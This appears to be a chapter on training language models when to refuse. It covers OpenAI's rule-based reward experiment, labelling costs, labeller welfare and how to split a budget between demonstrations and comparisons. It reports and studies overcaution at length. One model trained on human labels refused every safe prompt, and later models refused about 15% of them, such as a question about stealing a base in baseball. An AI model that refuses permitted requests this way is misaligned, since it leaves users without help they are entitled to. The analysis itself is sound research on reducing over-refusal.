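Both versions began with models and data focused only on helpfulness, with nothing related to safety in the data. The team then added about 6,700 conversations, each ending with a user message. Some of these messages asked for something unsafe, some only touched on a sensitive subject, and others were ordinary requests.

The written policy was a simplified example covering erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. It assigned each kind of request to a hard refusal, a soft refusal or an answer. For instance, a request to classify hateful text called for an answer. The team used 5,871 of the conversations for training. Human labelers had marked 2,679 of these for an answer, 2,679 for a hard refusal and 513 for a soft refusal.

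### What the human labellers did

The labellers had already spent several months on similar prompts under similar instructions. For each prompt, they generated four responses with a helpful-only model and rated each from 1 to 7. The team asked them to make the four ratings as varied as possible, and they could give the model special instructions, such as to write a perfect refusal. They also supplied an ideal response, either one of the four or one they wrote themselves, which the team treated as a 7.

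The ideal responses became demonstrations for SFT, and the ratings became comparisons for the reward model. Ratings of 7, 5, 5 and 1, for example, give five comparisons, because the tied pair has no winner. This safety data made up about 3% of all demonstrations and 1% of the reward model's data.

Even experienced labellers fill gaps in their instructions with their own assumptions. In one of the team's experiments, some labellers ranking responses to messages about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

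In the rule version, the same preference depends on one line of the policy, under which an ideal soft refusal does not provide resources such as links. Researchers can change that line in a minute, but it is so broad that it could penalize a response for giving a hotline number that is right for the user's country.

### How the rules became a reward

The researchers broke the written policy into 21 yes/no statements about a response, which they call propositions. Examples are "contains a short apology", "is judgemental" and "contains disallowed content". People had checked responses against Sparrow's rules, but here a grader model judged every statement.

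The grader was the large helpful-only model after SFT. For each statement, it received the conversation, the response, a description of the policy and a few worked examples, and answered yes or no. The reward used the probability of "yes" instead of the answer, so a doubtful case counted for less than a clear one. The team also multiplied these probabilities to estimate how likely the response was to belong to each of five classes, from ideal to disallowed. The statement and class probabilities together were the features, with 20 for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for answers.

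With φᵢ for the features of a response and wᵢ for their weights, the total reward in RL was

R = R_help + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

R_help is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons. The other terms are the rule-based reward.

Besides writing the policy, people did two things in this pipeline. Researchers labelled 518 model-written responses, marking statements about each one true or false, and reworded the grader's instructions by hand until its answers matched theirs well. Of the responses, 268 were to prompts that called for an answer, 132 to prompts that called for a hard refusal and 118 to prompts that called for a soft refusal. If the researchers judged each response on every statement used for its type, they gave about 7,600 yes/no answers in total.

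The finished grader agreed with them 93.6% of the time on average. It was best at recognising threatening language (99.6%) and worst at judging whether a response fully complied with the request (82.9%). These figures come from the set the researchers used to tune the instructions, so the grader was probably somewhat less accurate on new responses.

The weights needed no human ratings. For each prompt, a helpful-only model wrote four responses of known quality. If the prompt called for a hard refusal, these were an ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults and one response with disallowed content. Automatic checks confirmed that each response had the intended traits. The team then chose the weights that minimised a hinge loss, averaged over pairs of responses:

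L = max(0, 1 − (R_better − R_worse))

The loss is zero once the better response leads by at least one point, so fitting doesn't push the two scores further apart. OpenAI says it aims to enforce safety preferences without changing the total score more than necessary, so that the helpfulness reward model still influences things such as writing style. The linear formula has so few weights that fitting it takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts for each type of response were enough.

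The ideal responses also served as demonstrations, so the rule version went through SFT and RL just as the human version did.

### Scoring one reply by hand

Suppose a user asks how to get away with shoplifting, and the model replies, "I'm sorry, but stealing is shameful and I can't help with that." The table scores this reply on four statements, using invented probabilities and weights.

| Statement | Probability of "yes" | Weight | Contribution |
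|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a short apology | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.475 |
| States an inability to comply | 0.98 | 1.0 | 0.980 |
| Is judgemental | 0.90 | −1.5 | −1.350 |
| Contains disallowed content | 0.01 | −4.0 | −0.040 |
| Rule-based reward | | | 0.065 |

If the helpfulness reward model gives the reply 0.70, its total is 0.765.

A plain "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" might get the same probabilities except for 0.02 on being judgemental. Its rule-based reward is then 1.385, and a helpfulness score of 0.20 brings the total to 1.585. The plain refusal leads by 0.82, which is less than one point, so the pair has a hinge loss of 0.18. Changing the weight on judgemental language from −1.5 to −2 would widen the lead to 1.26 and reduce the loss to zero. A list of shoplifting tricks with a 0.97 probability of disallowed content would lose almost four points on that statement alone, far more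 than its helpfulness score could add.

The real scores showed a similar pattern. On prompts that called for a hard refusal, the helpfulness reward model did not separate ideal refusals, faulty refusals and disallowed content. Adding the rules put the three in the right order. Weights set by hand generally led to more over-refusals than fitted weights did, although some of the resulting models were safer.

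A weak grader causes ranking errors more often on safe prompts than on prompts that call for a hard refusal. With the smallest grader, the combined reward ranked a flawed response above the ideal one in 32.7% of comparisons on prompts that called for an answer and 5.2% on prompts that called for a hard refusal. With the largest grader, the rates were 1.5% and 0.3%. Accordingly, models trained with smaller graders over-refused more.

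### The model that refused every safe prompt

The first model trained on the human labels had a perfect safety score, but it refused every test prompt it should have answered. Mu and colleagues traced the problem to the kinds of response labellers had compared.

The reward model can learn to rank refusals low on safe prompts only if one of the labeller's four responses is a refusal. The instructions called for varied responses but didn't specify how often a safe prompt should come with a refusal, and only a third of the safe prompts had one. Because the data had as many safe prompts as prompts calling for a hard refusal, refusals appeared as good responses about three times as often as bad ones.

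The reward model therefore gave refusals of safe prompts almost the same average score as helpful answers, so RL could push the model towards refusing. This happened even though safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. The helpfulness comparisons contained no unsafe requests, and probably few of them ranked a refusal below an answer.

The fault was in what the labellers had never been shown. Every rating they gave could have been correct, so checking the ratings one by one would not have revealed the fault.

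To fix this, the researchers wrote a list of about 50 refusals. For each of about 2,700 safe prompts, they replaced one of the less-than-ideal responses with a refusal from the list, so that every safe prompt had a refusal ranked below a better response. They then trained a new reward model. This took no new ratings, because refusing a safe prompt is already wrong under the written policy.

The team discovered the problem only after RL had finished, and then compared the reward model's average scores for refusals and for answers on safe prompts. A developer who makes this comparison before RL can catch the same fault with much less compute.

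Mu and colleagues argue that rules avoid this failure because the grader penalises any needless refusal the model writes. That holds only if the prompt is correctly identified as safe. In the rule version, software sorted the prompts, and human labellers agreed with it on 85% of those it marked for an answer. At that rate, training rewarded an answer on about 430 of the 2,855 prompts marked this way where people wanted some form of refusal. Likewise, people disagreed with the software's label on about 250 of the 2,537 prompts it marked for a hard refusal.

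The mix of prompts mattered for the rules too. Soft refusals were poor in style at first, when there were about a quarter as many soft-refusal prompts as safe prompts. Adding soft-refusal prompts until the numbers roughly matched improved the style without hurting the other measures.

### Results for the large model

All other results for the human labels come from the repaired data. Researchers on the team compared the finished large models by judging responses without knowing which model had produced them. The last column of the table shows results from a separate automatic test on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

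| Safety training | Safe responses | Safe prompts not refused | F1 | Safe responses, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness data only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% | 69.3% |
| Human labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% | 99.8% |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% | 96.0% |

The model trained on human labels gave no unsafe responses in the human evaluation but refused about 15% of the safe prompts. It refused to give the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball, while the rule-trained model answered the question. Of 198 safe prompts from XSTest, the human-label model refused nine and the rule-trained model refused one.

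Training on human safety labels produced a lower F1 score than no safety training. This ranking depends heavily on the mix of prompts, four-fifths of which were safe. If all the unsafe responses came from the 70 prompts that called for a refusal, the helpful-only model failed on about a third of them and the rule-trained model on about one in seven. The WildChat results better reflect behaviour on unsafe prompts, and there the helpful-only model failed 31% of the time.

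The rule-trained model wrote unsafe responses to 4.0% of the WildChat prompts, compared with 0.2% for the human-label model. The ratio was about four to one when measured with two other automatic tools, one of them Meta's Llama Guard. A developer who considers one dangerous answer much worse than several needless refusals could reasonably prefer the human-label model.

The three models hardly differed in general ability. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the rule-trained model scored 74.4%, the human-label model 75.6% and the helpful-only model 75.9%.

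### From SFT to RL on the same human labels

Meta's experiment with Llama 2 did not establish whether RL itself causes extra refusals. Mu and colleagues list scores for their medium model after SFT and after RL in their appendix, so the two stages can be compared directly.

The safety and over-refusal headings in the appendix table seem to be swapped. As printed, they would mean that the human-label model was safe only 75.3% of the time after RL and answered 99.3% of safe prompts. But the main text reports that adding rules to this model's reward cut over-refusals by 16%, which fits the rise from 75.3% to 91.7% in the column headed as safety. Swapping the headings would also match the results for the large model, which combined near-perfect safety with many over-refusals. The table below therefore swaps them. The appendix's figures for RL on outdated safety labels fit the headings as printed,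 so the mistake may not affect the whole table.

| Safety training, medium model | Safe responses, SFT → RL | Safe prompts not refused, SFT → RL | Ideal hard-refusal style, SFT → RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness data only) | 71.1% → 84.9% | 97.3% → 95.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Human labels | 90.9% → 99.3% | 88.7% → 75.3% | 53.9% → 93.8% |
| 518 human labels | 75.6% → 94.9% | 96.7% → 71.5% | 1.1% → 1.2% |
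| Rules | 89.7% → 94.5% | 90.0% → 93.7% | 56.2% → 76.7% |

After SFT, the human-label and rule versions were almost equal on safety, the share of safe prompts answered, and F1, but they diverged during RL. With the human reward model, safety rose by 8.4 points while the share of safe prompts answered fell by 13.4, a change several times larger than the standard errors of about two points. F1 fell from 89.8% to 85.7%. With the rules, all three measures rose, including F1, which went from 89.9% to 94.1%.

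Whether RL makes a model refuse too much therefore depends on the reward. Even RL on helpfulness alone made the model considerably safer, while it answered only slightly fewer prompts. Mu and colleagues suspect that helpfulness data encourages politeness, which may go along with safety.

The human reward model improved the style of refusals beyond what the demonstrations had taught. It raised the share of hard refusals in the ideal style from about half to 93.8%, compared with 76.7% for the rules. It was much less effective at teaching the model when to refuse.

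SFT trained the model on the labellers' ideal responses, while the reward model learned from their ratings. RL started from the SFT model, so the table shows what RL added to SFT, not what RL would do alone. In the rule version, leaving out the safety demonstrations before RL lowered the share of safe prompts answered from 93.7% to 88.8%, so these demonstrations evidently still helped after RL had started.

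A developer can keep a cautious reward model trained on human labels and add written rules to it. When the team did this, the share of safe prompts answered rose from 75.3% to 91.7%, but safety fell from 99.3% to 96.2% and ideal style from 93.8% to 83.5%. Adding the rules to another reward model, whose safety labels no longer matched the written policy, reduced over-refusals by about ten points and made the trained model slightly safer.

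### The run with 518 human labels

The human version had more than 23,000 ratings (5,871 training prompts with four responses each), far more than the rule version. To compare the two with the same number of labelled responses, the team cut the human data to 518 responses, or about 130 prompts at four responses each, balanced across topics and types of response. The prompts used in RL stayed the same.

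Mu and colleagues describe the result as slightly worse than both other versions on safety and over-refusal. With the headings exchanged, it was about four points worse on each measure than the version with the full human data. It was about as safe as the version with rules, but answered 71.5% of safe prompts, compared with 93.7% for that version. Its refusals almost never had the ideal style.

The 130 demonstrations had little effect. After SFT, the model was only a few points safer than the helpful-only model and still answered nearly every safe prompt. Bianchi and colleagues saw some effect from 100 demonstrations, but those made up about 0.5% of the training set. If the 5,871 ideal responses in the full human data were 3% of all demonstrations, 130 would be less than 0.1%, so the ordinary examples may have outweighed them.

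RL then raised safety by 19 points and cut the share of safe prompts answered by 25 points, the largest loss in the table. The team attributes this to having too few comparisons to teach the reward model which requests to refuse and which to answer.

The comparison was less even than the equal number of responses suggests. The reward model had to learn the whole policy from 518 human ratings. In the rule version, researchers used the 518 labelled responses only to correct a grader that could already interpret words such as "apology" and "judgemental", and the grader then judged every response that the model wrote during RL. Different people also did the labelling for each version. Mu and colleagues call the comparison a ballpark estimate.

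### Other explanations for the gap

The experiment does not isolate the effect of replacing people with a model, because the rule version also asked narrower questions and fed the answers straight into RL instead of using them to train a reward model. Either change could have reduced over-refusal even if people had still done the judging. Sparrow's developers found, for example, that labellers agreed more when they judged specific rules. Having people answer the 21 yes/no statements, or training an ordinary reward model on the grader's verdicts, would help separate these causes, but the team reported neither.

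More careful human data might also have narrowed the gap. The list of 50 refusals stopped the model from refusing everything, but the medium model still refused about a quarter of safe prompts. The replacements were stock refusals that the labellers had not chosen for each prompt. Refusals that the model itself wrote during training might have taught the reward model more, because those are the responses it has to score in RL.

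The two versions also relied on different people. Labellers rated the human data, while researchers on the team labelled the 518 responses for the grader and later judged the finished models. If the researchers read the policy differently from the labellers, the evaluation would have favoured the rules even if both groups had applied it carefully.

In the automatic evaluation, the grader assessed responses using the same statements that had shaped the rule version's reward, so its mistakes in training could go unnoticed. The team used new prompts and turned the grader's probabilities into yes/no verdicts without the fitted weights, but this does not remove the shared errors. The human evaluation gives some reassurance that the grader did not overrate the model trained with it. People found that the rule-trained large model answered 97.0% of safe prompts, compared with 95.0% in the automatic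 evaluation. For the human-label model, the figures were 84.7% and 84.4%, though the two evaluations used different prompts for both models. No such check exists for the medium model, so the comparison between SFT and RL relies only on the grader.

Lyu and Rahmani object instead that, although the fitted weights are easy to inspect, a language model still decides whether each statement is true, and its reasons are hidden. A researcher can see that a reply lost 1.35 points for being judgemental, but not what in the reply led the model to that verdict. Their own method also relies on a language model's verdicts, though it records each one.

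All the evidence comes from OpenAI's tests of its own method on internal models. The behaviour was also unusually easy to specify. A reader can check in seconds whether a hard refusal contains an apology, a statement that the model can't help, and nothing more. OpenAI acknowledges that rules are harder to write for subjective tasks such as judging an essay, and suggests combining them with human feedback for those tasks.

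Refusals have since become harder to specify. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, OpenAI calls its old all-or-nothing policy on illicit requests "an appropriate posture for early non-reasoning models". The 2024 rules required a hard refusal to contain only a brief decline, so they would have penalized the reasons and alternatives that safe-completion training rewards. Changing that rule is easy, but a grader that checks for alternatives also has to judge whether they are safe and useful to the person asking.

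## What labels cost and how to divide a budget

A labelling project usually costs much more than the number of labels times the price per label, because researchers also have to write instructions, check the results and replace labels that a new policy makes wrong. Much of that work remains when a model does the labelling.

### The parts of the cost

A developer who collects human judgements about refusals pays in seven ways:

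- **Labels:** The price of a comparison, rating or demonstration depends on the length of the text and the labeller's expertise.
- **Instructions and training:** Researchers turn the written policy into instructions with worked cases, and labellers practise on them.
- **Audits:** An expert checks a sample of the labels.
- **Repeat labels:** Several people judge the same item, because one person's verdict on a boundary prompt is unreliable.
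- **Relabelling:** A change in the policy makes some of the old labels wrong.
- **Delay:** The model keeps changing while the developer waits for labels.
- **Distress:** Labellers read harmful material, and some of them have to provoke it.

Most of this fits in one formula for the total cost:

C = F + kpN + V(G + ukpN)

N is the number of items, such as pairs of responses, k is the number of people who label each item, and p is the price of one label. F is the cost of the first set of instructions, the training and the first audit. V is the number of times the policy changes. G is the fixed cost of new instructions and a new audit for each change, and u is the share of items that people then have to relabel.

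Audits are a fixed cost because the sample size depends on how common the errors are, and hardly at all on the size of the dataset. The random sample of 150 suggested earlier for finding a 2% error rate works equally well for 10,000 labels or 100,000.

Suppose three people label each item at $0.67 a label, F is $25,000, and the policy changes twice. Each change costs $8,000 and affects 30% of the items. A grader has the same fixed costs, but it labels each item for $0.001 and relabels everything after each change. The table gives the totals for these invented figures.

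| Items | Human labels | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $73,160 | $41,030 |
| 100,000 | $362,600 | $41,300 |

The grader's labels cost about a two-thousandth as much per item as human labels. For 10,000 items, however, the grader lowers the total cost by only 44%, because people still write the policy and check the results. The saving is much larger for 100,000 items.

Repeat labels are expensive for what they add. When labellers are split 60 to 40, using a panel of three instead of one labeller triples the cost but only reduces the chance of getting the minority's answer from 40% to 35%. A developer can save money by repeating labels only where people are likely to disagree. If 1,000 of 10,000 items are boundary prompts, labelling those three times and the rest once takes 12,000 labels instead of 30,000.

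Extra labels reduce noise but not bias. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while preference data from a model has low noise and high bias. A developer who uses a model as a grader should therefore spend more on audits than on repeated labels. Human labels can also be biased, as when the instructions Anthropic gave its workers led them to reward evasive replies.

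### Published prices

In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated what it cost to have a human or GPT-4 choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. Google Cloud's human annotation service charged about $0.11 for every 50 words, and the post and summaries averaged 304 words, so a human comparison cost $0.67. For GPT-4, they counted 830 tokens of input and 61 tokens of written reasoning, then doubled the cost because the model judged each pair in both orders, for a total of $0.06. Both estimates use list prices and leave out the cost of training labellers, hiring experts and setting up the model.

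Pricing labels by the word works better for summaries than for refusals. At Google's rate, comparing two one-line refusals would cost about $0.07 for 30 words, including the question. But deciding whether to refuse the shopkeeper's question can take longer than reading a page of harmless advice.

*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues at Tencent, 2024) reports that having three people label a pair costs ¥6.3. Each prompt had nine responses, which make 36 pairs, and the paper puts the human cost at about ¥150 per prompt, but 36 pairs at ¥6.3 would cost ¥226.8. Labelling the nine responses with GPT-3.5-turbo cost ¥0.32, so human labelling was between about 470 and 710 times as expensive.

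*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) used GPT-4o to create training data for school mathematics, at $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per comparison. For human work, it quotes $0.67 per comparison and a 2021 estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration.

In the November 2026 edition of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert puts the price of human preference data at about $1 or more per piece, and sometimes over $10 per prompt. A frontier model's judgement costs less than $0.01.

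| Source | Prices from | Task | Human price | Model price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 2023 | Compare two summaries | $0.67 | $0.06 |
| Li and colleagues | 2024 | Compare answers to general prompts | ¥6.3 per pair, three labellers | ¥0.32 per prompt, nine responses |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | 2025 (human estimate from 2021) | Write a demonstration | $0.50–$1.00 | $0.0023 |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | 2025 (human estimate from 2023) | Compare two responses | $0.67 | $0.0011 |
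| Lambert | 2026 | Give one preference judgement | $1 or more | Under $0.01 |

A human comparison cost about 11 times as much as one from GPT-4 in 2023, and at least 100 times as much as one from a frontier model in 2026. The gap has clearly widened, though the tasks differ too much to give an exact trend.

Cheap labels can still be bad value. In the Tencent study, human evaluators judged only 58.6% of GPT-3.5-turbo's choices correct, not much better than guessing. Adding steps that checked answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions against known solutions raised the accuracy to 68.4% and the price to ¥0.35 per prompt. Training on the basic labels lowered the share of responses that satisfied human evaluators by 4.58 percentage points, while training on the improved ones raised it by 2.08 points. On the 240-prompt test, these changes amount to 11 and 5 prompts.

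Finding useful prompts adds to the price of each label. To collect examples for refusal training, Li and colleagues gave their model 14,000 prompts from a public safety dataset. Only about 1,000 led to harmful responses that they could pair with safe rewrites. They found these responses with a keyword filter and GPT-4. If people had checked one response to every prompt instead, at $0.67 each, the search would have cost about $9.40 per useful pair.

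### Expert labellers and developers' spending

Experts cost far more than these prices suggest. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October 2026. Advertised rates for experts in law, medicine and finance vary widely. On 4 December 2026, the typical rate for roles open to US residents was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks public job boards. Actual earnings may differ from advertised rates.

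The price of a label also depends on how long it takes. *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes unusually careful labelling of responses to questions about images and videos. More than 50 people worked for two months, and eight experts checked their work and sent poor labels back. The project produced 120,000 comparisons from 30,000 questions. Labellers took over eight minutes on average for an image question that needed a long answer. At eight minutes per question, a labeller would earn $3.20 per question at $24 an hour, $40 at $300 an hour and $53 at $400 an hour.

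The developer also pays the company that recruits the labellers. Mercor, one of the largest of these companies, pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to a Chinese summary of its finances, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). At that ratio, the developer pays about $60 for work that earns the labellers $40.

Mercor's revenue gives some idea of how much developers spend. Weinberg and Hornstein, in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, report gross revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from makers of foundation models, so they paid Mercor about $560 million in six months. That total covers every kind of work and doesn't show how much they spent on refusals.

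Developers spend some of this money on written standards as well as labels. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese report on Mercor's workers, describes a project in which several hundred people wrote questions for a chatbot, an ideal answer to each question, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours. One worker had first seen an advertisement for copywriting work starting at $45 an hour. At that rate, a three-hour task would cost $135 in pay and about $200 with Mercor's share. A developer could reuse such a list to grade any number of responses to the same question, which a single comparison doesn't allow.

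### Delay and wasted labels

Lambert describes a typical contract for preference data as six weeks of weekly batches. A smaller contract costs about $500,000. The first weeks go largely to adjusting the instructions, and the developer can expect to discard more of the early data than the later data. If a third of the labels are unusable, labels bought at $0.67 each cost about $1.00 per usable label.

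Developers also have to book work in popular fields such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead, and they can't easily postpone a batch if the model isn't ready. Labels that they can't fit into their training system on arrival often become outdated. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that they never used in a final model. Relying on one supplier is also risky. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security incident in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July, according to 茄子.

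Delay reduces the value of comparisons more than that of demonstrations, because comparisons work best on responses from a recent version of the model. A good demonstration stays useful after the model changes, as long as the refusal policy stays the same. Lambert therefore describes buying demonstrations as less of a rush.

Labellers can rescue some items that would otherwise be wasted. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had labellers write a correct response when all the responses to a question were equally poor, and a version with a deliberate error when they were equally good. The same approach would suit refusal training. A labeller who sees four good answers to the shopkeeper could add a needless refusal. OpenAI's researchers later had to insert examples of this kind from a list.

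### Labeller welfare

Work on refusals exposes labellers to material that other labelling avoids. They may spend a day reading about abuse or suicide, or trying to make a model produce threats and slurs. Protecting them can mean collecting less data, which may be one reason DeepMind's Sparrow didn't improve on five of its rules. A developer that limits exposure should expect weaker results on the most disturbing topics unless it gets the data another way.

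A developer can pay for shorter shifts, counselling and time on less upsetting tasks, and let labellers skip items without losing money. If the budget leaves these measures out, labellers bear more of the strain of the work. If the measures take up a fifth of paid time, the price of each label rises by a quarter, from $0.67 to $0.84.

Dividing the work differently can also reduce the harm. A grader can handle the most graphic requests, with people checking a small sample, while labellers concentrate on boundary prompts. Many of these, such as the shopkeeper's question, are hard to judge but not distressing to read.

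Insecure work can do harm too. Katya (a pseudonym), the Mercor worker interviewed by 凤凰网, had to install monitoring software to get the job. Her first project stopped after two days, and a manager cancelled it several days later. The next offer came on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the introductory call. Worried that this job would vanish as well, she worked until she had to sleep. One person's account doesn't show how common this is. Such conditions can also hurt the developer, because tired people probably make more mistakes and cancelling a project loses labellers who have just learned the instructions.

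### A worked example from OpenAI's figures

The OpenAI experiment by Mu and colleagues shows how the number of labels and their price can offset each other. The prices in this illustrative calculation are assumptions.

The human version had about 26,800 ratings, four for each of about 6,700 conversations, including some that weren't used in training. The rule version had 518 researcher labels for tuning the grader. That is about 52 human ratings for each researcher label.

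At $0.67 each, the human ratings would cost $17,956. The 518 researcher labels, each made up of roughly 15 yes/no answers about one response, would cost the same at $34.66 each. If a researcher's time costs $100 an hour, that price pays for about 21 minutes per response. At five minutes per response, the labels would cost about $4,300. If the human ratings cost more, such as $10 for each prompt, the two totals would be equal at $129 per researcher label.

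Now suppose the policy changes in one of two ways. In the first case, hard refusals must include a reason. In the second, soft refusals must mention local sources of help. The table assumes that people redo every label for the affected type of request.

| Labels needed | Human ratings at $0.67 | Researcher labels at $35 |
|---|---|---|
| First version of the policy | 26,800 for $17,956 | 518 for $18,130 |
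| New rule for hard refusals | 10,716 for $7,180 | 132 for $4,620 |
| New rule for soft refusals | 2,052 for $1,375 | 118 for $4,130 |

On these assumptions, the rule version is cheaper to update for hard refusals and more expensive for soft ones. Soft refusals made up 9% of the training prompts but 23% of the researchers' labels.

However, the researchers wouldn't need to redo everything, because their labels record a separate answer for each statement and a new requirement affects only one of about 15 answers. Checking that answer would cost about $310 for hard refusals and $275 for soft ones. With a rating from 1 to 7, a labeller has to reconsider the whole response. The narrower labels therefore save the most money when the policy changes often.

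The example leaves out the time researchers spent rewriting the grader's instructions and the cost of running the grader throughout RL. If the grader checks 15 statements for each of 100,000 responses at $0.001 per statement, grading for a single run costs $1,500. The human labelling figure also excludes the time labellers spent writing ideal responses and the months they had already spent learning similar instructions. The two versions produced models with different strengths, so cost alone can't show which was better value.

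### Dividing a budget between demonstrations and comparisons

A developer also has to decide which kind of label to buy. Raghavendra and colleagues studied this with over 1,000 training runs on models with fewer than ten billion parameters. They varied the budget from 100 to 20,000 examples and allocated all, three quarters, half, a quarter or none of it to SFT and the rest to comparisons, mainly for DPO. The tasks were summarising, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school mathematics problems.

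With fewer than 1,000 examples, spending the whole budget on demonstrations worked best. As budgets grew beyond that, the best results came from spending a larger share on comparisons. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter of them demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 examples with three quarters demonstrations. At $0.67 per example of either kind, the smaller set costs $3,350 and the larger one $13,400.

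Training without demonstrations worked badly, especially in mathematics. The untuned model often answered with a single word or phrase, whereas the preferred responses showed their working. DPO penalizes moving away from the starting model, which made such a different format hard to teach. The researchers tested this with 10,000 examples, of which 10%, 1% or none were demonstrations. They conclude that less than 10% is enough to avoid this problem, and report gains of 15% to 20% on mathematics and similar tests. The effect on following instructions was more gradual.

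The balance also depends on how much demonstrations cost relative to comparisons. The team simulated prices for a demonstration ranging from a fifth of the price of a comparison to ten times that price. Demonstrations were the better purchase only when the budget was small or when they were much cheaper than comparisons. In most other cases, it was better to buy some demonstrations first and spend the rest on comparisons.

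None of the tasks involved refusals, so the best balance for refusals could be different. A short refusal is easy to imitate, so the first few hundred demonstrations may help more than they do in mathematics. The poor start could still matter, since the Index SLM team had trouble with human-written refusals that were unlike the model's own.

### How exact the division has to be

Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, asked how much a developer loses by choosing a slightly wrong division. If r is the share of the budget for SFT and P(r) is the resulting score, they call a division near-optimal when

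P(r) ≥ (1 − ε) × P_best

P_best is the highest score among the tested divisions, and ε is the tolerance. If the best score is 80 and the tolerance is 10%, any division that scores at least 72 qualifies.

The researchers used the same four kinds of task, with models of up to 14 billion parameters and budgets of up to 15,000 examples. They left budgets below 5,000 examples out of the main analysis because the results were too erratic. On most tasks, the divisions that scored within 10% of the best covered 55% to 75% of the possible range. This share generally grew with model size, partly because 10% of a higher best score is a larger allowance. Replacing DPO with GRPO gave a similar pattern, though the results fluctuated more.

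Divisions that worked well on small models usually worked well on larger ones too. The team recommends testing five divisions on the smallest model in a family, finding the range that meets the tolerance and choosing its midpoint. In tests with models of one to eight billion parameters, the midpoint also met the tolerance on the larger model 94.3% of the time with ε at 5%, and 97.1% with ε at 10%.

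These trial runs need little computation. The researchers estimate that training costs between $0.00002 and $0.0003 per example, thousands of times less than a human label. But to test every division of a 10,000-example budget, from all demonstrations to all comparisons, a developer needs 10,000 labels of each kind. Using human labels would be impractical, because the trials would need twice as many as the budget covers. The developer could use synthetic labels instead, which would cost about $34 for the full set at the prices Raghavendra and colleagues paid, but would then be assuming, without having tested it, that the best division for synthetic labels is also the best for human labels.

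The two studies are easier to reconcile if we separate scores from money. Scores tend to flatten as data increases, so a developer can waste many labels and lose only a little performance. Suppose a model trained on 5,000 well-divided examples scores 76, and one trained on 20,000 scores 80. If the 20,000 are divided poorly and the model scores 76, the result is only 5% below the best score, but three quarters of the money has been wasted.

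### Why refusals need a tighter tolerance

Wang and colleagues didn't test refusals either, and a 10% tolerance that is reasonable for summaries could be dangerous for refusals. If the best division of the budget produces safe responses to 99% of harmful requests, that tolerance accepts any division with a safe response rate above 89.1%, so the share of unsafe responses could rise from 1% to nearly 11%.

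A combined score has the same problem. In OpenAI's human evaluation, the three large models had F1 scores between 91.7% and 97.1%. With a 10% tolerance, all three would count as near-optimal, including the one with no safety training.

A developer could instead set a limit on harmful compliance and choose the budget split with the least over-refusal that stays within it. The table shows invented results from such a test.

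| Share of budget for SFT | Harmful requests answered unsafely | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| 75% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

With a limit of 2%, the developer would choose the equal split. Averaging the two success rates would give 96.5%, 97.25% and 96.5%, so the three divisions would look almost the same.

A stricter limit on the failure rate requires a larger test. If a model's true failure rate is 1.5%, an estimate from 500 harmful prompts has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, which is too large to tell reliably whether the model meets a 2% limit. With 5,000 prompts, the standard error falls to about 0.2 points. If people have to judge the responses, the developer must set aside part of the labelling budget for testing.

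### How much safety data to buy

Experiments on refusals also suggest when to stop buying the same kind of label. The table adds costs to the results Lu, Sinha and Varakantham got by training LLaMA 7B on safe demonstrations, assuming each further demonstration costs $0.75.

| Demonstrations | Added cost | Fewer harmful responses | Cost per response avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 100 to 300 | $150 | 30 | $5.00 |
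| From 300 to 500 | $150 | 23 | $6.52 |
| From 500 to 1,000 | $375 | 13 | $28.85 |

The last 500 demonstrations cost over four times as much per avoided failure as the 200 before them. They may still be worth buying, since one dangerous answer can do far more than $29 of damage. But over-refusal rose as the model became safer, so the later demonstrations also had a drawback that their price doesn't include.

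The choice of examples can matter more than their number. In the experiment by Xue and colleagues, 248 closely matched examples reduced over-refusal more than 22,000 ordinary ones did. At $0.75 each, the closely matched examples would cost $186 and the ordinary ones $16,500. Closely matched examples take more care to write, but even at ten times the price they would cost $1,860.
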